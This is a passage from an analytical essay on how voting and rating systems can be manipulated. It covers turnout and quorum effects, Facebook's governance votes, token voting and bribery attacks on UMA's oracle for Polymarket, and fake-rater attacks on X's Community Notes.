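where *B* is the value to that person of winning, *c* is the cost of voting and *q* is the probability that one vote decides the result. The complication is that *q* depends on what everyone else does. If nobody else voted, a single vote would settle the matter, and someone would have a good reason to cast it. If everybody voted, *q* would be tiny and many people would do better to stay at home. Turnout settles somewhere in between, where the last person who bothers to vote only just finds it worthwhile.

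*The Paradox of Voter Participation?* (Levine and Palfrey, 2007) reports a laboratory test in which the model's three main predictions held. Turnout was lower in larger electorates, higher in elections expected to be close, and higher among supporters of the less popular side. The model does not explain well why millions of people vote in national elections, where *q* is close to zero. A sense of duty probably explains much of that turnout, but few people feel a duty to vote on a software project's budget.

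These effects mostly favour the attacker. If turnout falls as membership grows, recruiting more members adds fewer votes than expected. Honest members who think a sensible result is safe will leave the voting to others, while a determined minority turns up. If the honest members learn that they are behind, some will vote, but only if they think the gap can close. In the 10,000-member example at 1% turnout, one more honest voter has no chance of deciding the result, because about 900 others would also have to vote. A public warning can help by getting them all to vote at once.

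The model also assumes that people know a vote is taking place. On a large platform, new cases arrive constantly and members usually choose which ones to look at, as the volunteers who rate Community Notes do, so most members never see most cases.

### Requiring more than a majority

A common response to this weakness is to demand a larger share of the votes. Suppose 100 honest people vote on a proposal, 80 for and 20 against, and it passes if at least half of all votes support it. An attacker who wants to block it needs more than 60 hostile votes. Under a two-thirds rule the attacker needs only more than 20, because 80 is exactly two thirds of 120 and less than two thirds of 121. In general, with *Y* honest votes in favour out of *T* and a required share θ, blocking takes more than

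$$\frac{Y}{\theta} - T$$

hostile votes. The next table compares this with the opposite attack, in which 80 of the 100 honest voters oppose a proposal and the attacker wants it to pass.

| Share needed to pass | Hostile votes that block a proposal with 80% honest support | Hostile votes that pass a proposal with 20% honest support |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 61 | 60 |
| Two thirds | 21 | 140 |
| Three quarters | 7 | 220 |

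A higher threshold makes a proposal harder to pass and easier to block. Whether that is an improvement depends on what happens when a proposal fails. A thief trying to take money from a treasury needs many more votes, but someone who made a false claim needs far fewer to block its correction.

In the 10,000-member example, a two-thirds rule would cut the number of honest voters needed to stop a harmful proposal from 1,000 to a little over 250, or from 10.2% turnout to about 2.6%. But honest members are right only 60% of the time, so a good proposal would get 60% of their votes on average and fail even without an attack. A two-thirds rule is practical only where well over two thirds of honest people agree.

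Xia mentions a less familiar kind of rule, under which a proposal needs a lead of at least the number of votes raised to a power between one half and one. With a power of three quarters, it would need about 66 of 100 votes, 5,500 of 10,000, and 51.6% of a million. The rule is close to a two-thirds rule in small votes, where chance and a few hostile accounts matter most, and close to a simple majority in very large ones. Xia calls such rules "quite artificial" and uses them only to show where the four-class theorem stops applying. Like other high thresholds, they make it easier for an attacker to block a proposal, because there is less of a lead to remove.

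### When staying at home defeats a proposal

A quorum can stop an attack that few people notice. Suppose the same 10,000-member organisation has a quorum of 1,000 votes, and the attacker wants to pass a harmful proposal. At 1% honest turnout there are only 298 votes in all, so the proposal fails. The quorum would also stop every honest decision with the same turnout.

Now suppose a warning goes round and 850 honest members vote. On average, 510 of them oppose the proposal and 340 support it by mistake. The attacker's 200 votes raise support to 540, so the proposal passes by 540 to 510 on a turnout of 1,050. If the 510 opponents had stayed at home, the proposal would have failed because 540 votes are too few to make the result valid.

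Opponents do best to abstain when they are likely to lose the count and supporters cannot reach the quorum alone. In Italy, a referendum to repeal a law is valid only if a majority of eligible voters take part, so people who want to keep the law often campaign for abstention instead of a "no" vote.

Abstention is risky if the supporters can meet the quorum themselves, as the BonkDAO attacker did with purchased tokens. Opponents usually can't tell in advance whether this will happen. If only half of them vote, they help the proposal reach the quorum, while the other half's votes are missing from the count against it. An ordinary quorum can reduce the cost to flip to zero for an attacker who only wants to block a proposal, because in an obscure case the proposal may fail simply because nobody votes.

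An organisation can remove the perverse incentive by counting only votes in favour towards the minimum. If the proposal above had needed 600 votes in favour, it would have failed with 540 whether or not its opponents voted. This rule doesn't stop an attacker who controls 600 votes, and it still blocks good proposals that too few people notice.

### Facebook's votes on its own rules

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook let its users vote on the rules of the site. The votes followed a protest in early 2009, when 150,000 users joined a group against new terms of service and Facebook withdrew the terms, according to *88% of Facebook Users Oppose Changes to Privacy Policy and Voting Rights* (2012) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. In a press release that February, Facebook (2009) promised that the result of a vote would be binding if more than 30% of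 all active registered users took part. After the first vote, a proposed change would be put to users only if it attracted enough comments, a threshold that Engelmann, Grossklags and Papakyriakopoulos give as 7,000 in *A Democracy called Facebook?*.

Facebook held three votes, and none came anywhere near 30%.

| Vote | Votes cast | Turnout | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009 | more than 600,000 | 0.32% | about 74% for the new rules | Facebook adopted the new rules |
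| June 2012 | 342,632 | about 0.04% | 87% for keeping the old rules | Facebook adopted the new rules |
| December 2012 | 668,872 | about 0.06% | 88% for keeping the old rules | Facebook adopted the new rules and ended the votes |

The turnout figure for 2009 comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook could have treated that result as advisory but chose to follow it, and its general counsel said the company would consider a lower threshold for future votes, as ABC News' *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents* reported. The threshold was still 30% three years later. In a statement reproduced in Benton's *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Facebook called the June 2012 result advisory because turnout was low. In *Our Site Governance Vote* (2012), Facebook vice president Elliot Schrage gave the same reason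 after the December vote and said that user comments had led to some clarifications. The company adopted its own proposal after all three votes, waiving the quorum in 2009, when voters agreed with it, and applying it to both 2012 votes, when they did not.

The gap between the two thresholds also widened as the site grew, as eWeek's *Facebook to End User Voting on Privacy Policies* noted. When Facebook had 200 million users, the 7,000 comments needed to force a vote meant one user in about 29,000, and the 30% quorum meant 60 million voters. At 1.06 billion users, the figures were one user in about 150,000 and 318 million voters. A small organised group could force a vote but had no hope of reaching the quorum. A website set up by the privacy activist Max Schrems helped to collect the comments that triggered the June 2012 vote. In *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, Schrage (2012)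 said the votes were ending because the comment rule had rewarded quantity over quality. Engelmann and colleagues found some support for this complaint, as many of the comments around the final vote were copied-and-pasted messages.

There is no sign that anyone attacked these votes with fake accounts. In December 2012 the old rules led by 589,141 votes to 79,731. If Facebook had simply followed the majority, reversing that margin of 509,410 would have taken about one extra vote for every 2,000 users.

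### Does low turnout mean that people are content?

Facebook's users may have stayed away because they did not mind the new rules. Someone who would accept either result loses nothing by not voting, and a vote among the few people who care may be better informed than one with a high turnout. The 2009 protest suggests that users could make themselves heard when they were angry. Facebook also advertised the votes. According to Adweek's *Facebook Governance Results*, its 2009 promotion included messages at the top of everyone's profile, advertisements and stories about people who had voted. In 2012 it used emails and the news feed.

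Other evidence suggests that users were not generally content. Arbel (2012), in *Poll*, reported an Associated Press-CNBC survey of 1,004 American adults from May 2012, a month before the second vote. Three in five Facebook users had little or no faith that the company would protect their personal information, and only 13% trusted it to. Yet about one user in 2,600 worldwide voted in June. The survey had no question about the proposed rules, and people can distrust a company without objecting to a particular change, so it doesn't show how the users who didn't vote would have voted.

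Many people seem not to have known about the votes. Lack of notice was one of the three main themes in the 5,269 comments that Engelmann and colleagues analysed from around the December vote. One user who had spent six days telling friends about the vote wrote that more than 99% of them had not heard of it. Others found Facebook's message in a spam or secondary folder after voting had closed. People who comment on a governance page are hardly typical users, but their complaints match what a protest organiser had told the Associated Press about the first vote (*Facebook to adopt new rules despite vote shortfall*, 2009). The timing did not help either, since Facebook announced its final proposal the day before Thanksgiving and allowed seven days for comments.

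For users who did know about the vote, casting an informed one took a lot of effort compared with anything one vote could achieve. Chris Silva, a user who spoke to the Boston public broadcaster WGBH for *Yet another shift in Facebook policies raises privacy concerns* (2012), did not have time to read and understand all the documents. Turnout was more than 300 million votes short of the quorum, so Silva's vote had practically no chance of making the result binding. Turnout would be low if users were content, didn't know about the vote, found it too much effort or thought it was hopeless, and we can't tell from the totals which of these reasons applied.

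A vote's security depends less on why members are absent than on whether they would turn up to stop an attack. A contented member who would oppose a theft adds nothing to the margin if the vote closes before they hear about it. Low everyday turnout is fairly harmless if an attack reliably brings out a reserve of honest voters in time. When Facebook's users voted in December 2012 on whether to keep the voting system, about twice as many took part as in June, but they still made up less than 0.25% of the quorum. In 2009, 150,000 protesters had achieved more through bad publicity than 589,141 voters did with ballots, which suggests that the reserve existed but the voting system was a poor way to use it. Facebook would have learned much more about the silent majority by asking a few thousand randomly chosen users whether they knew about the vote and what they thought of the changes than it did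 from the turnout.

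## When voting power can be bought

Unlike Facebook, which gave each user one vote, many cryptocurrency projects give one vote per token, so an attacker can gain votes by buying tokens on an exchange.

The two main arguments for token-weighted voting are that it works among anonymous members, where fake accounts would defeat a rule of one vote per person, and that large holders have the most to lose from decisions that damage the project and lower the token's price. The second argument makes sense for votes on how to run the project. It is weaker when holders rule on a fact about the outside world, because a wrong answer may not affect the token. Systems that settle facts this way therefore usually add rewards and penalties.

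UMA (Universal Market Access) is one such system. It is an oracle, a service that supplies facts to programs on a blockchain, and it settles disputed bets on the prediction market Polymarket. Under Polymarket's rules, someone proposes a result and puts down a bond, typically $750. Others have two hours to challenge it with an equal bond. If someone does, a new result is proposed, and if that is also challenged, holders of UMA's token debate the question for a day or two and then vote for about 48 hours. Voters have to deposit, or stake, their tokens. The losing side forfeits part of its stake to the winning side, as Devor (2026) explains in *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*.

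### Rewarding agreement

UMA rewards voters for agreeing with the majority because it has no separate way to check which answer is true. The hope that voters will still choose the true answer rests on the economist Thomas Schelling's observation that people who need to coordinate without talking tend to pick whatever option stands out. If the question is whether two governments have signed a treaty, the true answer stands out because every voter can look it up. A voter who expects the others to vote truthfully earns most by doing the same.

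However, a voter also gains nothing by being the only one to tell the truth among liars. If everyone expects a "yes" majority, voting "yes" pays best whatever the facts are. The defence therefore works only if everyone expects the others to vote truthfully, and voters can lose that expectation without any bribery, especially when the question is ambiguous.

Devor describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump had told reporters that the two had spoken, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. When a voter with about 10% of the voting power announced a "yes" vote in UMA's chat room, the odds of "yes" climbed to 96.5% without any fresh news of a conversation. Polymarket then declared that there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled on "no". Polymarket's statement partly explained how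 to read the rules, but the earlier jump in the odds can only have come from people guessing how others would vote.

### A bribe that costs nothing if it works

An attacker can exploit this dependence on expectations by making a binding promise to pay everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses. The promised payment is *P* plus epsilon, where *P* is the ordinary reward for voting with the majority and epsilon is a small extra amount. If the false answer wins, those voters collect the ordinary reward and the attacker owes them nothing. Buterin (2015) describes this attack in *The P + epsilon Attack* and credits the idea to the computer scientist Andrew Miller.

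Suppose the true answer is "no", the reward is $10 and the extra amount is $1. A single voter's earnings are then:

| How the majority votes | Voting "no" | Voting "yes" without the promise | Voting "yes" with the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| "Yes" | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Without the promise, which vote pays more depends on how the others vote. With it, voting "yes" pays $1 more than voting "no" if the majority votes "no", and $10 more if the majority votes "yes". Someone who cares only about the money will therefore vote "yes" even if they are certain that the attacker will fail. If most voters do this, "yes" wins and the attacker pays nothing.

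The attacker needs enough money for voters to believe the promise. With 1,001 voters, the worst result for the attacker is a defeat by 501 votes to 500, which costs 500 × $11 = $5,500. The attacker must also be able to check how people voted, which is often possible on a public blockchain. Devor, for example, matched UMA votes with Polymarket bets.

The attack fails if more than half of the votes belong to people who refuse bribes, because "no" then wins and the attacker has to pay everyone else. Buterin assumes that these altruists do not dominate the vote. He points out that Bitcoin has a similar weakness, since its miners (the operators of the computers that maintain its ledger) earn a reward only for working on the version of the ledger that prevails. Bitcoin has survived despite this, and Buterin suggests that altruism may be part of the reason.

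### What the defenders can do

One reply is to raise the penalty for losing. Paul Sztorc, who designed a similar voting system, proposed large deposits, with more of the deposit at risk the closer the vote. If each voter in the example could lose a $1,000 deposit, the attacker would have to promise $1,011 per voter and be able to pay up to $505,500. The attack would still cost nothing if it worked, so large deposits protect the vote only if no potential attacker can raise that much.

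Appeals force an attacker to win more than one vote. In the version Buterin considers, each round of voting decides who deserved the reward in the previous round, so a successful liar also has to corrupt every later round. He sees two flaws. If the attacker really does pay everyone in one distant round, whatever the result, voters in all the earlier rounds have a reason to go along. Money in the far future is also worth less today, so the attacker needs a very large but finite sum. Appeals help most if later voters are harder to bribe than earlier ones, but the design does nothing to ensure this.

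A defender could also make a counter-offer. To make "no" the better vote in every case, the defender must promise each "no" voter slightly more than $1 if "no" wins and slightly more than $10 if "yes" wins. The attacker can then regain the advantage only by paying voters even when "yes" wins, so the attack is no longer free. But with 1,001 voters, a successful defense costs a little over $1,000, and more if the attacker raises the bid, so someone must be willing to spend that much to get this one answer right.

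Buterin also considers a cheaper plan, in which the voters agree to split almost evenly, so that "no" wins narrowly and nearly half of them collect the attacker's money. But each "no" voter would earn more by switching to "yes", so the plan works only if voters keep the agreement anyway.

The last resort is to split the system. Buterin (2015) observes in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* that a large enough attacker can exploit many such systems, however carefully designed. Honest users can respond by moving to a copy of the system in which the true answer stands and the attacker's tokens are worthless. This assumes that users can recognise the honest copy and will agree to move there. The threat of a split also deters only attackers who care what their tokens will be worth afterwards. If the bets are in digital dollars, the company that holds the real dollars has to choose which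 copy to honour, because copying the ledger does not copy the money in the bank.

### The Ukraine minerals market

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April, with about $7 million traded. The price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between March 24 and 25, although the two countries had reached no official agreement, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (2025). UMA's voters had settled the market as "yes". Polymarket admitted that the result went against its own clarification but refused refunds, saying "this wasn't a market failure", according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

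Many users blamed one large holder. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket*, an article on the dispute, says this holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, or 25% of the total vote. An earlier CoinDesk article, *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025), names the wallet BornTooLate.eth as one of UMA's five largest voters, but with only about 1.3 million tokens. If 5 million tokens were 25% of the vote, 1.3 million would have been 6.5%.

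Neither share is a majority. Even with 25%, the holder needed at least a third of the remaining votes, so many other people must also have voted for a deal that did not exist. This fits a second account, reported in *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket*, in which a user on X blamed extreme negligence by Polymarket and UMA rather than an attack. The user said Polymarket issued its clarification only after everyone had committed their votes. UMA's supporters also denied that there had been an attack and said the system had worked as intended.

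The sums involved are not clear evidence of an attack either. The market's biggest winner made just over $55,000 and its biggest loser lost about $73,000, while CoinDesk estimated that BornTooLate.eth's tokens would have cost more than $2 million. The wallet had accumulated them over more than a year, which suggests that its owner did not buy them for this market. The small winnings do not rule out an attack, because the owner may have bet through several accounts or wanted the verdict for some other reason. The two explanations are also compatible, because if regular voters expected a large holder to vote "yes", the penalty for being on the losing side gave them a reason to vote the same way, whatever the holder's motive was.

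### What Polymarket and UMA changed

UMA's main change came in September 2025, when it let Polymarket restrict who may propose a market's result. Proposers need at least five proposals in the previous six months and an accuracy of at least 95%. By November the list had 177 addresses. UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) reports that incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68% in the first month, compared with August. One month is a short test, and other things may have changed. The restriction applies only to proposing a result. Anyone can still dispute a proposal, and token holders still make the final decision, so the change reduces the number of votes but doesn't make a vote harder to capture.

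Disputes have since become common again. Devor counted 354 token votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than three times as many as a year earlier. Polymarket replied that only 0.21% of its markets had needed a vote in the past 12 months. But these markets can be large. In April 2026, voters settled 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume, according to Outlook Money, and nine wallets had cast about half of all votes over three years.

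Voters often bet on the questions they decide. In a random sample of 50 disputes, Devor found 36 in which at least one voter had an active bet, and all of these votes matched the bets. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal analysis that found such voters in only about one in five disputes. The two analyses may have covered different periods or counted stakes differently. A vote that matches a bet does not prove dishonesty, since someone who sincerely believes the answer is "yes" would both bet and vote that way. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told Devor that the conflicted votes had not changed any outcomes.

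Polymarket's clarifications may now matter more than any single voter. In June 2026, UMA's holders had to decide whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by May 31. Strategy disclosed on June 1 that it had sold 32 bitcoins in the last days of May. Polymarket told voters that confirmation after the deadline did not count, as The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026) reports. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) gives the result as 98.6% for "no". An early instruction like this gives voters an obvious answer to agree on, which probably makes it harder for a rogue holder to change the result. It also means the vote adds little independent judgement to Polymarket's own.

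Polymarket has taken some questions away from the voters. Its markets on short-term price movements now settle automatically from a price feed, and its separate American platform does not use UMA. In July 2026 OpenZeppelin, a security company, audited UMA's connection to a new version of Polymarket's contracts. It described administrators who can set bonds, challenge periods and lists of proposers. A trusted operator must also settle each question before the system records a result. But contested questions on the international platform still go to the token holders. A lawsuit in July 2026 alleged that this process is open to manipulation, as Vigna (2026) reported in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*. In early December another market, about bitcoin wallets that supposedly belong to the currency's inventor, entered final review after two challenges, according to EconoTimes'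 *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*.

### Buying or borrowing a treasury

The motive is easier to see when token holders control a treasury, as in the BonkDAO raid. A vote at Compound, a cryptocurrency lending platform, was closer and more ambiguous. In July 2024 a group called the Golden Boys proposed moving 499,000 of Compound's tokens, worth about $24 million, into an investment product it had created. The proposal passed by 682,191 votes to 633,636, with 10 million tokens in existence.

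The proposal passed by 48,555 votes, so opponents could have defeated the $24 million transfer with about $2.4 million more in tokens. Critics called the proposal a governance attack, while the group behind it presented it as a way to earn a return on idle tokens. Public pressure and bargaining led the group to drop the plan within days, and Compound's contributors offered to work on a scheme to share the platform's income with token holders.

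An attacker may be able to borrow voting power instead of buying it. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency and deposited it in Beanstalk, a project that ran a digital currency. The deposit gave the borrower more than two thirds of the votes, enough to pass a proposal that emptied the project's reserves. The loan, the vote and the repayment all took place in a single transaction. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker paid little more than the loan fees for the votes. A simple remedy, which Compound uses, is to count only the voting power that people held before voting began. This stops attacks that use instant loans, but an attacker can still buy tokens early and wait.

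### The cost-of-corruption test

Designers of these systems usually judge them by asking whether corrupting the vote would cost more than it yields. If an attacker buys *k* tokens at price *s*₀ and can sell them afterwards at *s*₁, the system passes the test when

$$k\,(s_0 - s_1) + F > G$$

where *F* covers other costs, such as bribes and penalties, and *G* is the attacker's gain. BonkDAO clearly failed, since the attacker's tokens cost less than a quarter of the treasury even if they became worthless.

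The left side is easy to overestimate because the attacker still owns the tokens after the vote. If 20 million UMA tokens vote honestly, as the 25% figure from the Ukraine dispute would imply, an attacker needs slightly more than 20 million to outvote them. Buying these at the May 2026 price of 51 cents would cost about $10.2 million, ignoring the price rise such a large purchase would cause. If the price then falls by 30%, the attacker loses about $3.1 million.

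Penalties may add no protection. Polymarket told Devor that penalties discourage voting against a verifiable outcome, but UMA penalizes whichever side loses the vote. If an attacker won, the honest voters would forfeit part of their stakes to the attacker.

Bribing existing holders can be cheaper still. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman (2023) studied bribes to the miners who maintain a blockchain. The economist Eric Budish had earlier estimated that the necessary bribe was at most what the miners would lose if the attack succeeded. Newman shows that the bribe can be smaller, because each small miner hardly affects whether the attack succeeds and bears little of the damage.

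The same reasoning plausibly applies to token votes. Suppose all of a project's tokens are worth $46 million and a successful attack would halve their price. A holder of 0.01% would lose $2,300. If selling this holder's vote raises the attack's chance of success by only one in a thousand, the expected loss is $2.30, so a bribe of $3 might be enough. At that price, an attacker could buy the votes of 5,000 such holders, who together own half of all the tokens, for $15,000. If the attack succeeded, these holders would lose a total of $11.5 million.

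The right side of the test is even harder to estimate. An operator can count the money in a treasury or the bets on a question. By mid-June 2026, trading volume in a single disputed market on a peace deal with Iran had reached $345 million (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). The total value of all UMA tokens had been about $46 million the month before. Trading volume overstates what an attacker could win, because the same contracts can change hands many times. An operator could at least limit the bets on any one question.

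No such limit works for gains outside the system. Suppose corrupting a vote costs $3.1 million, more than fifteen times the $200,000 in open bets on the question, so the system appears to pass the test. A company that will receive $5 million under a private contract that treats the verdict as proof still comes out $1.9 million ahead without placing a bet. As with the private benefit in a decision market, the operator can't see this sum, and it may differ for every question. An attacker can also bet elsewhere that the token's price will fall, and so profit from the damage to the token that the test counts as a cost.

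## Community fact-checks that require agreement across camps

Extra votes help an attacker much less in X's Community Notes, which requires support from raters who usually disagree. Under this rule, called bridging, another thousand votes from people who already agree with each other should change very little.

Community Notes began in 2021 as Birdwatch, and by December 2025 about 1.3 million people had rated at least one note, according to Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes*. Meta, TikTok and Google have started similar programmes. Meta began with X's algorithm but now combines separate measures of "helpfulness" and "consensus", as Meta's *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025) explains. X publishes its code and, after 48 hours, its ratings, so most outside research concerns X.

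### How the score works

A volunteer can rate a note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", which X's software converts to 1, 0.5 and 0. The software then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the ratings at once. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the predicted rating of note *n* by user *u* as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here *μ* is a baseline that applies to every rating, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's viewpoint, each a single positive or negative number. The model predicts a higher rating when the two have the same sign and a lower one when their signs differ.

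The software infers viewpoints entirely from who agrees with whom, without being told who is on the left or the right, but in practice they match party politics closely. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the viewpoints with data on which politicians people follow. In all 13 countries they studied, the single number representing viewpoint captured the main political divide. In the United States, 95.0% of notes on posts by Republican members of Congress fell on one side of zero, and 94.6% of notes on posts by Democratic members fell on the other.

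X displays a note only if its helpfulness score *i*ₙ is above 0.40. If only one camp has rated a note and everyone in it approves, the note's helpfulness and its agreement with the raters' viewpoint explain the ratings about equally well. The software divides the support between these two terms by penalizing large values of each. With the weights listed in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), it penalizes helpfulness five times as heavily as viewpoint, so more than half of the one-sided support goes into the viewpoint term and doesn't count towards the 0.40.

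A simplified example shows the effect. Suppose there are two camps, with viewpoints of 0.5 and −0.5, and all raters are of average leniency. For a note with an average number of ratings (about 70), the formula gives these scores:

| Who rates the note | "Helpful" ratings overall | Score | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One camp only, all in favour | 100% | 0.28 | No |
| 90% from one camp, all in favour; 10% from the other, all against | 90% | 0.19 | No |
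| Half from each camp; all of one and half of the other in favour | 75% | 0.36 | No |
| Half from each camp; 85% of each in favour | 85% | 0.44 | Yes |
| Half from each camp, all in favour | 100% | 0.57 | Yes |

A note with 85% support can therefore pass while a note with 90% support fails. When the camps are equally represented, a note needs about 80% support overall. Even if one camp is unanimous, slightly more than 60% of the other has to agree.

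This makes simple vote-stuffing unattractive. A hundred fake accounts that all rate alike look like a hundred members of one camp, so most of their support goes into the viewpoint term. X also requires raters to have a verified phone number and an account at least six months old. Because the system is this cautious, most notes never appear. Of the 1.85 million notes in the January 2025 data that Selvam and colleagues used, X was displaying 7.9%. Raters had rejected 4.0%, and the remaining 88.1% did not yet have enough ratings or enough agreement.

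### Imitated disagreement

An attacker may want X to display a false or misleading note, for instance under a rival's accurate post. Bridging is meant to require support from people in both camps, but the software infers an account's viewpoint only from its past ratings. If one person runs several accounts and rates with some as the left would and with others as the right would, the software places them in different camps. When these accounts later support the same note, they look like people who usually disagree.

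Selvam and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus". They tested it offline by adding simulated accounts to X's historical data and running X's published code. The code gave the simulated accounts viewpoint scores between −0.4 and 0.4, so one operator could have supplied both camps.

They then took notes less than two weeks old (X locks a note's status after that) and calculated how many extra ratings would lift each one above 0.40. The next table gives the share of notes that would need fewer than ten.

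| Notes with a score below | Viewpoints the simulated accounts reached | Full range of real viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 (rated "not helpful") | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter of notes) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half of notes) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| 0.40 (all notes below the threshold) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure is that up to 10.7% of notes scoring below the median could pass this way, but this assumes more extreme viewpoints than the simulated accounts achieved. With the viewpoints they did achieve, the figure is 7.0%. Almost no notes in the lowest quarter could pass with so few ratings, and no note could pass if raters had clearly rejected it. The attack works mainly on notes that honest raters found mediocre or had not agreed about. This is still a serious weakness if the attacker also writes the note and can make it sound plausible.

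The analysis also showed that a hostile rating can raise a note's helpfulness score. With the raters' own numbers held fixed, the formula amounts to fitting a straight line to the note's ratings, with the raters' viewpoints along the horizontal axis. The note's helpfulness is the height of the line at a viewpoint of zero. Suppose everyone who has rated a note has a viewpoint near −0.5 and likes it. If someone at −1 then rates it "not helpful", the line tilts, which lowers its left end and raises its height at zero. Selvam and colleagues say this is rarely the best way to raise a score, and they call it arguably undesirable.

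### What the $30.50 leaves out

Selvam and colleagues put the cost of promoting one note at about $30.50. They assumed ten ratings from ten accounts, with a prepaid phone number for each account at $3 a month and about five cents' worth of labour per rating:

$$10 \times \$3 + 10 \times \$0.05 = \$30.50$$

This estimate covers only the cost of beating the rating formula, and it understates even that. It includes one month of phone service, but accounts must be six months old before they can rate. If the attacker had to keep the phone numbers for all six months, they would cost $180. The estimate also omits the labour of building a rating history for each account. In the simulation, each account rated 100 notes beforehand, which at five cents a rating comes to $50 for ten accounts. On these assumptions, the total is about $230, still very little for a political campaign or a company with a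 scandal to hide.

An attacker could reuse the same accounts on many notes to spread out their cost, but X has safeguards outside the formula that make this riskier. Its software looks for accounts that rate the same notes in suspiciously similar ways, and can discard their ratings or recompute the scores without them. It also recomputes each score without the most active 0.1% of raters and holds a note back for more ratings if the new score is too low. Heavily reused accounts are more likely to trigger both checks. Another rule requires at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the political divide, but this barely slows an attacker who already has accounts on both sides.

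Displaying a note also leads more volunteers to see and rate it, so a bad note may soon drop below the threshold again. The attacker then has to keep adding ratings, much as a manipulator in a prediction market has to keep buying. This may not deter an attacker who needs the note to stay up for only a few hours, for example on the eve of a vote.

Other simplifications, though, may overstate how many ratings a careful attacker would need. Selvam and colleagues chose the extra ratings one at a time instead of searching for the best combination, and they gave every hostile account average leniency. The $30.50 figure is therefore best read as a sign that the formula itself offers little protection against imitation, so the other safeguards have to provide most of it.

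### Hiding a note takes only one camp

A high threshold for agreement makes it easier to block a fact-check than to get one approved. An attacker who wants a false claim to stand only has to keep one camp from agreeing, and doesn't need to imitate anyone to do so.

In the simplified example, 60 people rate a note, 30 from each camp, and 27 in each camp find it helpful. Its score is 0.48. Nine new "not helpful" ratings from one camp bring the score just below 0.40. X sometimes lets a note stay up until its score falls below 0.39, which here would take only one more hostile rating. Under simple majority rule, overturning the original lead of 54 votes to 6 would take 49 new votes. Selvam and colleagues found the same pattern in X's data, where a handful of hostile ratings would have pushed many displayed notes below the threshold. Neither the example nor this finding accounts for the other safeguards.

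Truong and colleagues studied suppression on a larger scale. Nobody can observe real raters' intentions, so the team simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, with about 1.8 million ratings distributed as they are on X, and ran X's code on the result. Because the team had set the true helpfulness of every note, they could count the software's mistakes. Some of the raters were "bad raters" who behaved normally except that they marked down helpful notes with a particular political leaning.

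Suppression of the targeted notes began when bad raters made up about 5% of all raters. At about 20%, X's software published none of the targeted notes that deserved publication. Other notes were almost unaffected, so a reader who saw good corrections on other subjects would have had no reason to suspect anything. In more polarized simulated populations, where honest raters disagreed more or chose notes along party lines, as few as 5% bad raters could suppress 90% of the targeted notes.

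To filter out unreliable raters, X drops people whose ratings match the final verdicts less than two thirds of the time. In simulations where bad raters marked down every helpful note, the filter caught most of them when they were few. Once they made up about 12% of raters, they could change the verdicts, so their ratings matched and the filter stopped removing them. UMA's penalties have the same flaw because they also measure honesty by agreement with the result.

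Five per cent of X's 1.3 million raters would be 65,000 people, and no one has documented an operation of that size. But the simulation scattered bad raters at random across all notes, whereas an attacker who wants one verdict would send them all to one note. The nine hostile ratings in the example above are 13% of that note's 69 ratings, and anyone with nine eligible accounts, or nine like-minded friends, could supply them. Truong and colleagues' simulated data is also limited because real raters have more complicated biases than a single number can capture. Even without bad raters, the software failed to publish 30–40% of the helpful notes under favourable conditions.

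### Suppression in practice

An attacker can get hostile ratings most easily by asking an audience for them. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes an influencer with more than 100,000 followers who claimed that Hurricane Milton was a "manufactured weather event". When X displayed a correcting note, the influencer asked followers to vote it down. Within an hour the note received a surge of "not helpful" ratings, and it then disappeared. Another commentator, Jackson Hinkle, made 24 such appeals during 2024, and half of the posts involved no longer have visible notes. The researchers could not determine the cause in each case. They also looked for foreign influence operations in the ratings and found no strong evidence of effective manipulation.

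These followers were presumably real people with one account each, so no check for fake accounts would catch them. Many may have sincerely disliked the notes, but their ratings were far from independent, because one person with an interest in the verdict had told them how to vote.

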